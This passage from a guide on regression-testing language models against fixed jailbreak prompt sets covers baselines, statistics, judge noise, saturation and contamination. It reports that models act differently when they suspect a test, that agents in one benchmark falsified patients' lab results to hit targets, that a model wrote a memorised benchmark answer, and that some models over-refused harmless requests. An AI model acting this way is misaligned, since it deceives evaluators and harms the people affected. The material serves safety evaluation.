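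The evidence on whether awareness makes models behave more safely is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that voiced awareness had little effect on what open-weight reasoning models did, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on the safety benchmark FORTRESS. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode the model reasoned that refusal might be the correct answer in a simulated test, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

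Comparisons like the one for DeepSeek can't separate the effect of awareness from the effect of the prompt, because a blatantly harmful request may be both easier to recognize as a test and easier to refuse. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of awareness more directly by intervening inside the model QwQ-32B. They found the artificial neurons whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their usual level for other text. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests, and it refused less often. The refusal rate fell even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

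The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from losing the same neurons' direct push toward refusal. The rest might come from awareness that the model didn't voice or from other internal changes, and the experiment couldn't separate these causes. Voiced awareness is therefore a useful warning sign, but the developer can't correct the failure rate by discarding every response that mentions a test, because that would also remove a biased selection of prompts, probably the ones that are most obviously tests.

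A search of the reasoning will miss awareness that the model doesn't express. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking the model afterwards doesn't solve this, because its answer doesn't show whether it recognized the test while responding. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a draft by a single author, found that the prompts were a better guide than the reasoning. Six models refused prompts labeled as evaluations 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts written to resemble ordinary use. The two groups contain different prompts, so differences in what they request may explain part of the gap.

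Models' awareness of being tested distorts a regression test less when it stays constant from one model to the next than when it changes. If Models A and B suspect a test equally often and react in the same way, both measured failure rates are too low, but the comparison may still be fair. If Model B recognizes the test more often and becomes more cautious as a result, the extra caution can hide a real loss of safety.

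Such changes do occur between closely related versions. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study in which the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute compared two open models, OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1. Voiced awareness nearly doubled in the later version, although according to the developer's documentation the only difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues also found much more voiced awareness in the same model family after the reinforcement-learning stage of training.

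The developer should record how often each model version mentions a test and what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its limits. A single count of responses that mention a test would combine these two cases. If the model often mentions a test, the developer can rewrite prompts to look more like real use, but the rewritten prompts form a new version of the corpus.

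I would be too strict to reject every run in which a model mentions a test, since for some models few runs would remain.

  

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. A developer can still accept such a run as a baseline, record how often the model appeared to recognize the test alongside the failure rate, and treat the result as weaker evidence about real use.

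### What to store with the run

A failure rate is of little use as a baseline if nobody can repeat the test that produced it. Larsen publishes a good example of a run record, which includes even the versions of the inference software, the type of graphics chip and the number of requests processed together. The next table lists what the developer should store for Model A.

| Item | Why it matters |
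|---|---|
| Exact model snapshot | A product name can point to a different model next month |
| System prompt | It can change the failure rate without any change to the model |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, random seeds and maximum response length | In Larsen's tests, the share of requests with changing labels rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B between temperatures 0 and 1 |
| Reasoning setting | A model may respond differently when it reasons before answering |
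| Available tools | They change what the model can do with a harmful request |
| External classifiers, on or off | A filter can block a response that the model would have given |
| Inference software and hardware | They can change responses even at temperature zero |
| Judge version, instructions, temperature and rule for reading its output | Any of these can change a label while the response stays the same |
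| Corpus version | Results from different prompt sets aren't directly comparable |
| Every prompt, response, status code and label | The developer can compare versions prompt by prompt and check old labels |

The records in the last row take the most storage and are the easiest to neglect. Zhang and colleagues kept individual labels for the disguised prompts but not for the plain ones. They had sent the same requests in both forms, but without the missing labels they couldn't compare the results one by one. They had to treat the two sets as unrelated and report wider margins of error. Full responses are even more useful than labels, because a developer that replaces the judge can have the new one label the old responses. Some responses may contain dangerous material, so the developer should restrict access to the archive.

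An average over several settings is harder to use as a baseline. For tests without a system prompt, Anthropic combines the results from having the model's "thinking" mode on and off. If the combined rate gets worse, a reader can't tell which mode caused it. The developer in the example should store a separate result for each setting it offers users.

### Separate baselines for the model and the system

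Users rarely interact with just the model. A deployed system also has a system prompt and often has filters that block dangerous requests or responses, so the developer needs one baseline for the model alone and another for the whole system.

A filter can hide a decline in the model's safety. Suppose Model A gives forbidden help on 1% of prompts, its successor does so on 4%, and a filter stops 95% of those responses for both models. The system's failure rate rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. In a run of 400 prompts, expected failures rise from 0.2 to 0.8, which the developer would probably miss. But the model is now four times as likely to give forbidden help, which benefits anyone who gets around the filter. Testing the model alone is more likely to detect this change, but it can't reveal that someone has switched the filter off by mistake.

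Anthropic reports most of its harmful-request tests both without a system prompt and with a near-final version of the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer product. With that prompt, Claude Opus 5's share of harmless responses rises from 96.34% to 98.54%. The choice of configuration can also change which model looks better. In longer conversations about child safety, Opus 5 responded appropriately less often than Opus 4.8 without the system prompt (86% against 89%) but more often with it (99% against 96%). The margins of error are too wide to show that either difference is real, but a developer that looked at results from only one configuration could reach the wrong conclusion.

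Neither configuration is the full deployed system, because Anthropic ran these tests without the real-time monitoring it uses in production. It tested its cyber safeguards separately, on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 that it considers representative of the final model. The snapshot may be representative, but for a stored baseline it is safer to test the exact combination of model and safeguards that users will get.

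### When to run the corpus again

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sets out when to repeat a fixed set of regression tests. The framework grew partly out of work on an assistant for clinical research software. Zhou calls for an automatic rerun whenever one of these changes:

- the model version or the company that provides it
- the prompt templates, or the method that ranks documents for the model to use
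- a large part of the document collection that the model draws on

Here, "prompt templates" means the product's own instructions to the model, not attack templates. For a jailbreak corpus, the developer should also account for changes to sampling or reasoning settings, tools and external classifiers, since each can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

Zhou also recommends rerunning selected tests periodically on the live system. This is useful for companies that rent a model, because the provider may change it without any visible change in the company's own software. Scheduled reruns can catch such changes if the company has a pooled baseline and knows how much the results normally vary.

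If the developer changes the judge or the corpus rather than the product, it needs a new result for Model A as well.

Zhou advises organizations to decide in advance which results will block a release, require further review or start an incident response. Zhou's framework comes from a review of earlier work and experience with one product, and Zhou doesn't measure whether it prevents failures. The advice is still sensible, because a team that sees 4 failures the day before a launch will be tempted to find a reason to accept them.

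## Deciding whether a later run is worse

Model A passed all 400 prompts and Model B failed four. Because both models answered the same prompts, the developer can compare them one prompt at a time. This is usually more sensitive than comparing overall pass rates, because differences in difficulty between prompts affect both models alike.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Each prompt has one of four outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only the old model fails, or only the new one does. Prompts on which the models agree don't show which is safer, so the exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the models were equally safe, each changed result would be equally likely to be a new failure or a repaired one. The test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of at least as many new failures as the developer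 saw.

With b repaired failures and c new ones, the one-sided p-value is:

p = [C(b+c, c) + C(b+c, c+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. Model A had no failures to repair, so b is 0 and the formula simplifies to 0.5^c. Model B's four new failures give a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Five new failures would be significant, with a p-value of 0.031.

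A one-sided test checks only whether the new model is worse. A two-sided test also checks for improvement, which doubles these p-values, so it would take six new failures to reach significance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided test to check whether making a model cheaper or faster to run has reduced its accuracy, and detects losses as small as 0.3%. A regression test also checks whether a change has made the model worse, so a one-sided test is reasonable if the developer chooses it before seeing the results.

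The p-value doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. Four new failures and no repaired ones give 0.0625 whether the corpus has 400 prompts or 40,000. The p-value measures the evidence that something changed, and the developer needs the failure rates to judge how large the change is.

Most baselines contain some failures, so b is usually above zero. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (*Enmo Safety*, 2026) wrapped GPT-5.3-Codex in extra safety instructions and filters that they had developed on another model. The share of attack prompts with an unsafe result rose from 8.0% to 13.3%. The wrapper repaired 4 failures and caused 10 new ones, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.18, too high to rule out chance. Larger counts can give a clearer answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026) tested a defense that sends several scrambled copies of a prompt to the model and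 takes a vote. They found 43 attempts that succeeded only without the defense and 15 that succeeded only with it, which gives a p-value of 0.0003.

The coin-toss argument fails if the developer chose Model A's run because it was clean, or if the new failures share a cause. If all four used the same attack template, Model B may have a single new weakness, and the evidence is closer to one toss than to four. In the example, each failure involves a different request and a different template.

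A pooled baseline slightly changes the calculation. Model A's pooled runs produced 4 failures in 2,000 responses, and Model B's single run produced 4 in 400. If all eight fell on different prompts and the models were equally safe, each failure would have a one-in-six chance of falling in Model B's run. The chance of four or more falling there would be about 3.1%, which is stronger evidence against Model B than the single clean run gave.

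### Resampling the prompts that failed

The test covers the four failures as a group, so the developer checks each prompt separately by sending it to both models 50 more times under the same settings.

| Prompt | Model A failures | Model B failures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0/50 | 20/50 | A regression |
| Translation | 3/50 | 4/50 | An old weakness that the baseline missed |
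| Encoding | 0/50 | 1/50 | A rare failure, with too few cases to compare |
| Fiction | 0/50 | 0/50 | A mistake by the judge, or a very rare failure |

Model B is almost certainly worse than Model A on the role-play prompt. If both models had the same failure rate on it, the chance that all 20 failures would come from Model B would be about one in 11 million. On the translation prompt, Model B's one extra failure is no evidence of a change, because Model A also fails about 6% of the time and so had a 94% chance of passing a single attempt. The developer still has to fix this weakness, but Model B didn't introduce it.

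The developer should leave the original responses out of these counts. It picked the four prompts because Model B had failed on them, so including those failures would bias the comparison against Model B. For the same reason, the resampled results can't replace the failure rate for the whole corpus.

Resampling only the failed prompts can also miss regressions. If Model B fails on a prompt 20% of the time, it will pass a single attempt four times out of five, and the developer would then not resample that prompt. Running the whole corpus several times on both models is better if the budget allows.

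### What varies when the model stays the same

Some of the difference between two runs comes from the judge or the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both by attacking Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, with 100 harmful requests. An automated search rewrote the text around each request to find wording that worked. They ran the search three times from different random starting points, with no safeguard in place, and recorded which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.620, where 1 means identical results and 0 means no relation. At the study's success rate of about 74%, this implies roughly 15 of the 100 requests changed outcome from one run to the next.

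To isolate the judge's effect, they collected two separate groups of verdicts on the same set of responses and compared the majority verdicts. The correlation was 0.926, and 1% to 8% of labels differed, depending on which safeguard the responses came from. Most of the variation between runs therefore came from the attack. Single verdicts were less reliable than majorities. When the judge labeled the same response twice at temperature zero, the two labels differed 4.7% of the time.

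Reusing stored prompts avoids the variation that comes from searching for new ones. A developer who instead runs a fresh automated attack on every new model should first run the attack twice on Model A to see how much the results differ. Judges are inconsistent mostly on borderline responses, and a set of plain refusals contains few of those, so the 4.7% figure doesn't mean that 19 of Model A's 400 labels would change on a second reading.

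The judge in this study also declined to label 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge labeled 167 of those 240 as successful attacks. Counting the missing labels as passes would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for the affected defenses. The same error could hide a regression, because the judge may decline more often when a model gives more dangerous answers.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) tested four automated attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Attack success fell by 12 to 24 points when a prompt needed ten harmful verdicts out of ten to count as a success, instead of the usual single verdict. It didn't fall at all when the judge's temperature was zero, so the paper attributes the drop entirely to the judge's randomness. Starting an attack from a different random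 seed moved most results by up to 20 points and one by 50. These sizes are rough because the test set had only 10 prompts, so a different result on one prompt moved the rate by 10 points.

Setting the temperature to zero made the judge consistent in that study but not in the one by Alotaibi and Ahmed, so developers shouldn't rely on it alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had their judge label each response five times and kept the majority label. They also gave identical responses the same label wherever they appeared, so two identical refusals couldn't count as a difference between models.

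Requiring the judge to find the same response harmful more than once can remove noise from its verdicts, but requiring the model to give more than one harmful response would hide real failures. Model B fails on the role-play prompt 40% of the time, so an attacker would need two or three tries on average. A rule that counted a failure only when all ten attempts produced harmful responses would catch this in only about one test in 10,000.

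### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equal safety

Model B's p-value is above 5%, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. The data don't show that the models are equally safe, though many readers would conclude that from the report. With 4 new failures in 400 prompts, the true rate of new failures could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found a p-value of 0.18, yet the measured rate of harm rose on every benchmark of harmful requests.

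*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) calculates the effect of this mistake for a new model that is worse than the old one by 0.20 on some score, when the developer tolerates a loss of 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who releases the model unless the test detects an unacceptable loss will release it 55.8% of the time, compared with 0.083% for one who releases it only when the test rules out an unacceptable loss.

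The stricter approach is a non-inferiority test. Before the run, the developer sets a margin, δ, the largest increase in the failure rate it would accept. It then estimates the increase, Δ, with a confidence interval. The null hypothesis is that the new model is unacceptably worse, or Δ ≥ δ. The developer rejects this hypothesis only if the upper end of the interval is below δ. A small or noisy sample therefore makes release harder, whereas it makes release easier under the ordinary test.

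Margins from other kinds of testing are too loose for jailbreaks. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, allows accuracy to fall by 2 points, and *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows 3 points on coding tasks. If a model almost never fails, a 2-point margin would accept a successor with a true failure rate of nearly 8 in 400. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would have severe consequences.

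If the developer uses the 0.5-point margin from the earlier example of gradual decline, Model B doesn't pass, because the increase could be as large as 2.3 points. A second clean run wouldn't have passed either, since zero new failures in 400 is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.75%. With one response per prompt, passing would require at least 598 prompts with no new failures. Repeated runs also help if the developer only wants to compare the models on these 400 prompts. If each model failed on 4 of 2,000 responses, the upper bound on the increase would be roughly a quarter of a point.

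A model can fail a non-inferiority test without being worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026), which studies controls on AI agents, ran six comparisons on the same 15 tasks. Four failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two comparisons with the same model configuration gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133. The paper correctly concludes that it had too few tasks, and the remedy is to collect more data.

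### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. A two-sided test needs 4,670. The numbers are the same whether the rate halves or doubles. They follow from a standard formula:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

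The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection, and p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Small changes take many more prompts to detect because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts.

HarmBench has 400 prompts, as many as the developer's corpus. Kaur estimates that it would detect this halving only 18.7% of the time. A corpus of that size can still usefully bound one model's failure rate, because comparing two low rates takes far more data than bounding one.

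Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as unrelated. Pairing the results by prompt reduces the number of prompts needed when the models tend to fail on the same ones, but a model that almost never fails can share few failures with its successor. If Model A never failed and Model B's true failure rate were 1%, the 400-prompt corpus would have only a 37% chance of producing the five new failures needed for significance. At a true rate of 2%, the chance would be 90%. The developer will therefore usually detect a rise from almost nothing to 2% but often miss a rise to 1%.

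### Testing many harm categories

A developer usually wants a separate result for each kind of harm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The Holm correction limits that chance. The developer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

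The correction is severe for a small corpus. With a clean baseline, the smallest p-value falls below 0.005 only if one category has at least eight new failures. If the developer's 400 prompts were spread evenly over ten categories, Model B would have to fail on at least a fifth of the prompts in one category.

*Certifying Model Upgrades* points out that a correction that makes harm harder to detect can make releases riskier. If the developer releases a model unless a test detects harm, the correction makes a harmful model more likely to pass. Adding categories then weakens the protection in each one.

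Non-inferiority testing avoids this problem when the model has to pass in every category. A model that is unacceptably worse in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing in all of them, even without a correction. However, each added category gives a good model another chance to fail through bad luck or too little data.

### Whether attack success rates are comparable at all

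In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, arguing that differences in attack success rate often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Using measurement theory from the social sciences, they find that many such conclusions compare unlike quantities or rely on measurements with low validity, which don't capture what the researchers want to know.

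A regression test largely avoids the problem of comparing unlike quantities, because only the model changes between runs. But even a single team's measurements can become inconsistent. Khan and colleagues found that their judge had been counting a summary of a malicious instruction as obedience to it. They corrected the judge, said the earlier results could not be compared with later ones, and used the new version for every condition in the next comparison.

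The same judge can work less well on one model than on another, so using identical procedures doesn't ensure a valid comparison. Suppose the judge catches 90% of Model A's failures but only 60% of Model B's, whose harmful answers are subtler. If Model A truly fails on 2% of prompts and Model B on 3%, both will have a measured failure rate of 1.8%. Adding prompts would make both measurements more precise without correcting this error. The developer can check for it by having people label a sample of responses from both models and comparing what share of each model's failures the judge missed.

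The objection from Chouldechova and colleagues therefore applies much more strongly to rankings of different companies' models than to a well-run regression test. The developer can trust the direction of a large change on its own corpus if the judge is about equally accurate for both models. Such a change is much weaker evidence that one model is safer in general.

### What comparisons of successive models have found

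*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares nine pairs of successive models. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives an AI agent 40 simulated workplace tasks in which it can reach a performance target by breaking a rule, such as by falsifying patients' lab results to fill a clinical trial. These tasks aren't jailbreaks, since nobody asks the agent to break the rule, but the comparison works like a regression test because the same panel of judges scores both models on the same tasks.

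The rate of misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. To test which changes were larger than chance would explain, Li and colleagues drew 40 tasks at random with replacement, recalculated the difference between the two models on that same draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. Only two of the nine intervals excluded zero, and misconduct rose in both pairs, from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The largest improvement, a drop of 11.8 points between Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro, had an interval from −26.0 to +2.3.

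"Better in five, worse in four" is therefore too favorable a summary. The data establish two regressions in the rate of misconduct and no improvements, although average severity clearly fell in three families. The evidence is also limited because Li and colleagues ran each version of a task only once, at temperature zero, and no person checked the judges' scores. The Grok result would easily remain significant after a Holm correction for nine pairs, but the GPT result would be borderline, judging from its interval.

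In the same study, Grok 4.20's misconduct rate was 19.1 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B's. The paired interval for that difference runs from 5.2 to 32.9 points, which excludes zero, so the gap is real on these tasks. A reader who compared only the models' separate intervals could miss the gap, because those intervals overlap (48.7% to 76.2% for Grok 4.20 and 30.0% to 57.5% for Qwen3.6-27B).

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested four models that accept images and compared them with their predecessors. They used 363 adversarial prompts, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and human raters scored the responses. They report that attack success fell in three of the four model families. But the predecessors' results come from an earlier study that tested them only in English, while the overall rates for the new models average English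 and Spanish.

| Model family | Old model, English | New model, English and Spanish | New model, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 62.4% | 41.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen | 38.6% | 33.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT | 19.2% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Claude | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

The English-only rates still fall in three families, so the general finding holds, but the sizes of the drops change a good deal. GPT's improvement shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1 because most of it came from adding Spanish prompts, on which GPT-5 failed less often.

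The slight improvement in GPT's English average from GPT-4o to GPT-5 also hides two large changes in opposite directions. Attack success fell from 30.1% to 17.7% on text-only prompts but rose from 8.4% to 18.6% on prompts with images. This is a good reason to examine categories separately, even though each test then has less power.

### A rule that depends on severity

A single threshold for every harm would treat four insulting jokes the same as four sets of instructions for building a weapon. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a framework for deploying language models that separates failures a company can reasonably put a price on, such as a mistaken refund, from severe ones it can only rank. The company weighs the priced failures against the system's benefits. It sets a maximum probability for each severe failure, and no benefit can justify exceeding that limit. Abbas and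 colleagues don't test the framework, but the distinction is useful for deciding on a release.

A corpus of 400 prompts can't show that a severe failure stays below a limit such as one in 100,000. In a severe category, the developer can instead hold the release if a person confirms that Model B gave forbidden help and the model does so again on a fresh attempt, without waiting for a significant p-value. If 50 more attempts produce no second failure, the developer should run several hundred, because zero failures in 50 is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

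This rule will sometimes hold back a model that is safer overall, which is acceptable if a severe failure would do far more damage than a delay. But if Model A fails on the same prompt about as often, holding back Model B leaves users with a model that has the same weakness, so the developer needs a fix that works for both models, such as a filter.

In a mild category, one failure or a small rise isn't enough to stop a release. The developer compares the interval for the increase with the margin it set in advance:

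- If the whole interval is below the margin, it releases the model.
- If the whole interval is above the margin, it holds the model back.
- If the interval contains the margin, it collects more responses.

The developer should also set the number of extra rounds in advance, as it does for the baseline runs. If the result is still unclear after the last round, the developer keeps Model A.

For Model B, the decision depends on what the role-play prompt asks for. If it asks for help with a biological weapon, 20 failures in 50 attempts are enough to stop the release, even though the original comparison was not statistically significant. If it asks for insulting jokes, the developer should repair the weakness but base the release decision on the failure rate across the category. With four new failures in 400, the increase could be anywhere from about zero to 2.3 percentage points. That range includes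 the 0.5-point margin, so the developer would need more responses before deciding.

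## How a fixed prompt set stops measuring robustness

Suppose the developer keeps its 400 prompts for three years and every release passes. The counts would look the same whether the models had become harder to jailbreak or the prompts had stopped finding failures that still exist. A prompt set can lose its value because every model now passes it, models have trained on its prompts, testers built it around one model's weaknesses, or attackers have improved since it was written.

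### Saturation

A prompt set is saturated when nearly every model gets the maximum score, so the scores no longer distinguish the models. A prompt that every recent model refuses on every attempt adds almost nothing to a paired comparison, because its result will rarely differ between the two runs.

Suppose only 20 of the 400 prompts can work against Model A, each about 5% of the time. A run produces one failure on average, counting each prompt that works as a failure. A successor three times as vulnerable to those prompts would average three. If the two models failed on different prompts, the one-sided p-value for one failure against three would be 0.31. If 200 of the prompts worked 5% of the time, the same change would raise the expected count from 10 to 30, and the p-value, again assuming different prompts, would be about 0.001. A set of 400 prompts is therefore likely to detect this change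 only if many of them are borderline.

A fixed prompt set can saturate among the most robust models while still separating them from weaker ones. This happened with *Adversarial Robustness*, a retired leaderboard from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models. It ranked models by how many of 1,000 human-written prompts drew a seriously harmful response. In the final ranking, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 violations (±8), and GPT-4 Turbo Preview came sixth with 20 (±11). The margins of the top six all overlap, so their order is unreliable. GPT-4o, in last place with 67, was still clearly worse than those six.

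Scale AI marked the leaderboard as deprecated from January 2025 without giving a reason. Saturation is a plausible reason, since Maginative's *Scale Launches Leaderboard to Provide Better Evaluations for Frontier AI Models* reported that the company planned to refresh its test sets to prevent it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, first on the old list, has a risk score of 53.86 on FORTRESS, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. That score is among the worst listed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fifth on the old list, has the best score at 12.96. The two benchmarks measure different things. For FORTRESS, Scale AI has three model judges answer a list of questions about each response, then averages the share of answers that indicate harm. Even so, Gemini's rank on the old list was a poor guide to how it would do on harder prompts.

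Saturation depends on the models as well as the prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six leading models from different companies. All six scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the AnthropicRedTeam set, but their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. HarmBench could still rank those companies' models, but GPT-5's successor could improve on its score by at most 0.02. For a regression test, the developer should judge saturation on its own releases.

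Anthropic has had this problem with its tests of single harmful requests. In November 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses 99.78% of the time, up from 99.14% for Claude Opus 4.1, and described the tests as nearing saturation. Three months later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that near-perfect scores made the tests less useful for finding changes in behavior.

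Anthropic therefore built an experimental set of 140,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The old set had 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the new set, Anthropic reworded the harmful prompts to make their intent less explicit and added elaborate justifications or academic framing to the harmless ones. The next table gives the English results for both sets.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, old set | Same, harder set | Refusals of harmless requests, old set | Same, harder set |
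|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The harmful half of the new set was barely harder than the old one, and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on it. But it had far more prompts, which made the measurement precise enough for a gap of 0.10 points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to be statistically significant. Anthropic's reviewers read the responses and saw no meaningful difference in safety.

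The harmless half worked much better. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused the fewest harmless requests on the old set and the most on the new one. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as an attempt to fake a legitimate purpose, which the old prompts had barely tested. The old scores therefore ranked the models incorrectly for this kind of request.

OpenAI made a similar change. The *o1 System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o and the o1 models performed "close to perfectly" on the company's standard refusal test, and that OpenAI had added a harder one. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the standard test was too saturated to show small changes and that OpenAI planned to stop publishing its results. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, consists of multi-turn conversations that resemble real use.

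On the new set, gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about illicit activity. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers rated the sexual-exploitation failures as low severity. The new set could show both improvements and regressions because scores on it were not already near the maximum.

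The same card includes a test of known jailbreaks, which was also nearly saturated. The slower reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, gave safe responses at least 99.5% of the time in all four harm categories. OpenAI's more recent set of cyber jailbreaks is less saturated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in that set and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

A positive control won't reveal saturation, because a model without safeguards will fail almost any corpus, including one that can't separate two well-defended models. The developer should also run a model that it knows to be slightly less robust than the current release, such as an older version or an earlier training snapshot. If the corpus doesn't separate the two, it probably won't detect a loss of that size in the next release.

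Another useful check is to count the prompts on which at least one recent release has failed in repeated runs. If only 20 of 400 qualify, the prompt set is much less sensitive to small changes than you would expect from its size.

### Training on the test

A model can also reach the ceiling because it has learned the prompts. Often, a tester finds a jailbreak, the safety team adds it and a few variants to the training data, and the next model refuses it. The model is now safer against that attack. But the prompt mainly tests whether the model retained that training, so it provides much less information about attacks that weren't in the training data.

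Prompts can also enter training by accident. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3, a public training dataset that includes jailbreaks collected from real users. The dataset already contained some of the prompts from the benchmarks they planned to use.

Scale AI keeps its test sets private to keep them out of models' training data. This helps, but testing a commercial model still requires sending the prompts to the company that runs it. Scale's red-teamers had practiced on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and Scale AI acknowledged that past attacks might have entered those models' training data and strengthened their defenses.

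The usual way to find such overlaps is to search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Chang and colleagues used runs of eight tokens to identify and remove benchmark prompts that matched the training data. For its capability benchmarks, Anthropic instead removes documents from the training data. It drops a document if more than 40% of its 20-token runs also appear in a benchmark. It also drops documents that contain several exact question-and-answer pairs or a canary string, a distinctive marker that benchmark authors insert so that others can filter out their material.

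These filters miss reworded copies. If someone changes every eighth token of a prompt, no run of eight tokens matches the original. Anthropic found that rephrased questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, had remained in Claude Opus 4.5's training data. On one of them, the model's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model wrote 237. That was the correct answer to the question, and the model had apparently memorized it.

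A model that has memorized a jailbreak leaves no such obvious sign, because a memorized refusal looks like any other refusal.

Searching training data for jailbreak prompts also takes more care than searching for exam questions, because each jailbreak prompt combines a request with a template. Forty prompts that share a long template will all match a training example that uses it, even if the example's request is unrelated. If a template encodes the request, the prompt may share no text with a plain copy of that request. The developer should search for requests and templates separately.

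When the search finds a training example that matches a corpus prompt, it is usually better to keep the example and mark the prompt as one the model has trained on. Removing the example from training could leave users less protected.

A developer can also test for memorization by writing fresh prompts with the same harm categories and attack families and comparing failure rates. Suppose a later version, Model C, fails on 4 of the 400 old prompts and 16 of 400 fresh ones. If the two sets were equally hard for it, the chance of at least 16 of the 20 failures falling on the fresh prompts would be only about 0.6%.

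The fresh prompts might be harder, so the developer should also run both sets on an older model that finished training before anyone wrote either set. If that model fails at the same rate on both, memorization is the more likely explanation for Model C's result.

The result also depends on which part of the prompt is new. If the developer puts new requests into the old templates, a model that has learned to recognize those templates will refuse them too, so the comparison won't reveal the problem. The developer can detect it by putting the old requests into newly written templates from the same families. If Model C does equally well on those, it has probably learned something general about the attack family, which was the purpose of the training.

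Both comparisons depend on knowing when people wrote the prompts and what had entered training by then. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of the card's alignment tests it had built after training the model. Developers should record the same information for every prompt in a jailbreak corpus.

### Fit to one model

Testers often collect jailbreaks by attacking one model and saving whatever works. The saved prompts reflect that model's weak points, but the model's successor may have different ones even if its training was almost identical. Chang and colleagues measured how much those weak points vary.

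They started with DataDecide, a public collection of models that share a design but were pretrained (trained to predict text) on 25 different mixtures of text. For each mixture, the collection includes three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model. The runs differ only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the data.

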